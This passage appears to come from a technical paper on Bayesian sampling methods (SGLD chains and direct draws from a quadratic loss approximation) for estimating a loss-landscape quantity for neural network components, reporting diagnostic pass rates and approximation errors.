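Both samplers passed the checks on the recorded loss in 405 of the 630 pairs, but they passed for every recorded quantity in only 329. Most failures occurred at nβ of 100,000 and above, where the stiffest directions required small steps and the chains decorrelated slowly in the others. Other failures came from feed-forward blocks at the largest radius, 0.4, where the chains left the region. SGLD faces the same obstacles, but here the diagnostics detected them.

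For the chains that passed, the real loss and its quadratic approximation gave estimates within 1.2% of each other at a radius of 0.05. At a radius of 0.15, the real loss gave estimates up to about 10% higher. At the inverse temperatures where chains passed reliably, the estimate was still proportional to nβ, so these runs did not show where it becomes a count.

Ji and colleagues got past that point by drawing directly from the quadratic approximation. Let A = nβF + I/r², where F is the matrix of second derivatives of K at the checkpoint. The program generates a random vector w with covariance A and solves Au = w. The solution u has covariance A⁻¹AA⁻¹ = A⁻¹, which is the covariance of the approximate posterior. Solving the equation requires repeatedly multiplying vectors by F, but the draws are independent, so no chain has to mix.

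They made six such draws per setting for 33 components at 28 checkpoints. At the most demanding setting (r = 0.0125, nβ = 64 million), every draw stayed inside the region and the loss strongly shaped the distribution. Minibatch SGLD did not achieve this combination with any tether they tried. The estimated correction for the non-quadratic part of the loss had a median of 0.03% of the estimate. That correction is itself an approximation, and it met their accuracy criterion in 70% of cases at this setting. The cases that did not meet it were feed-forward blocks, for which the largest correction was 2.4%.
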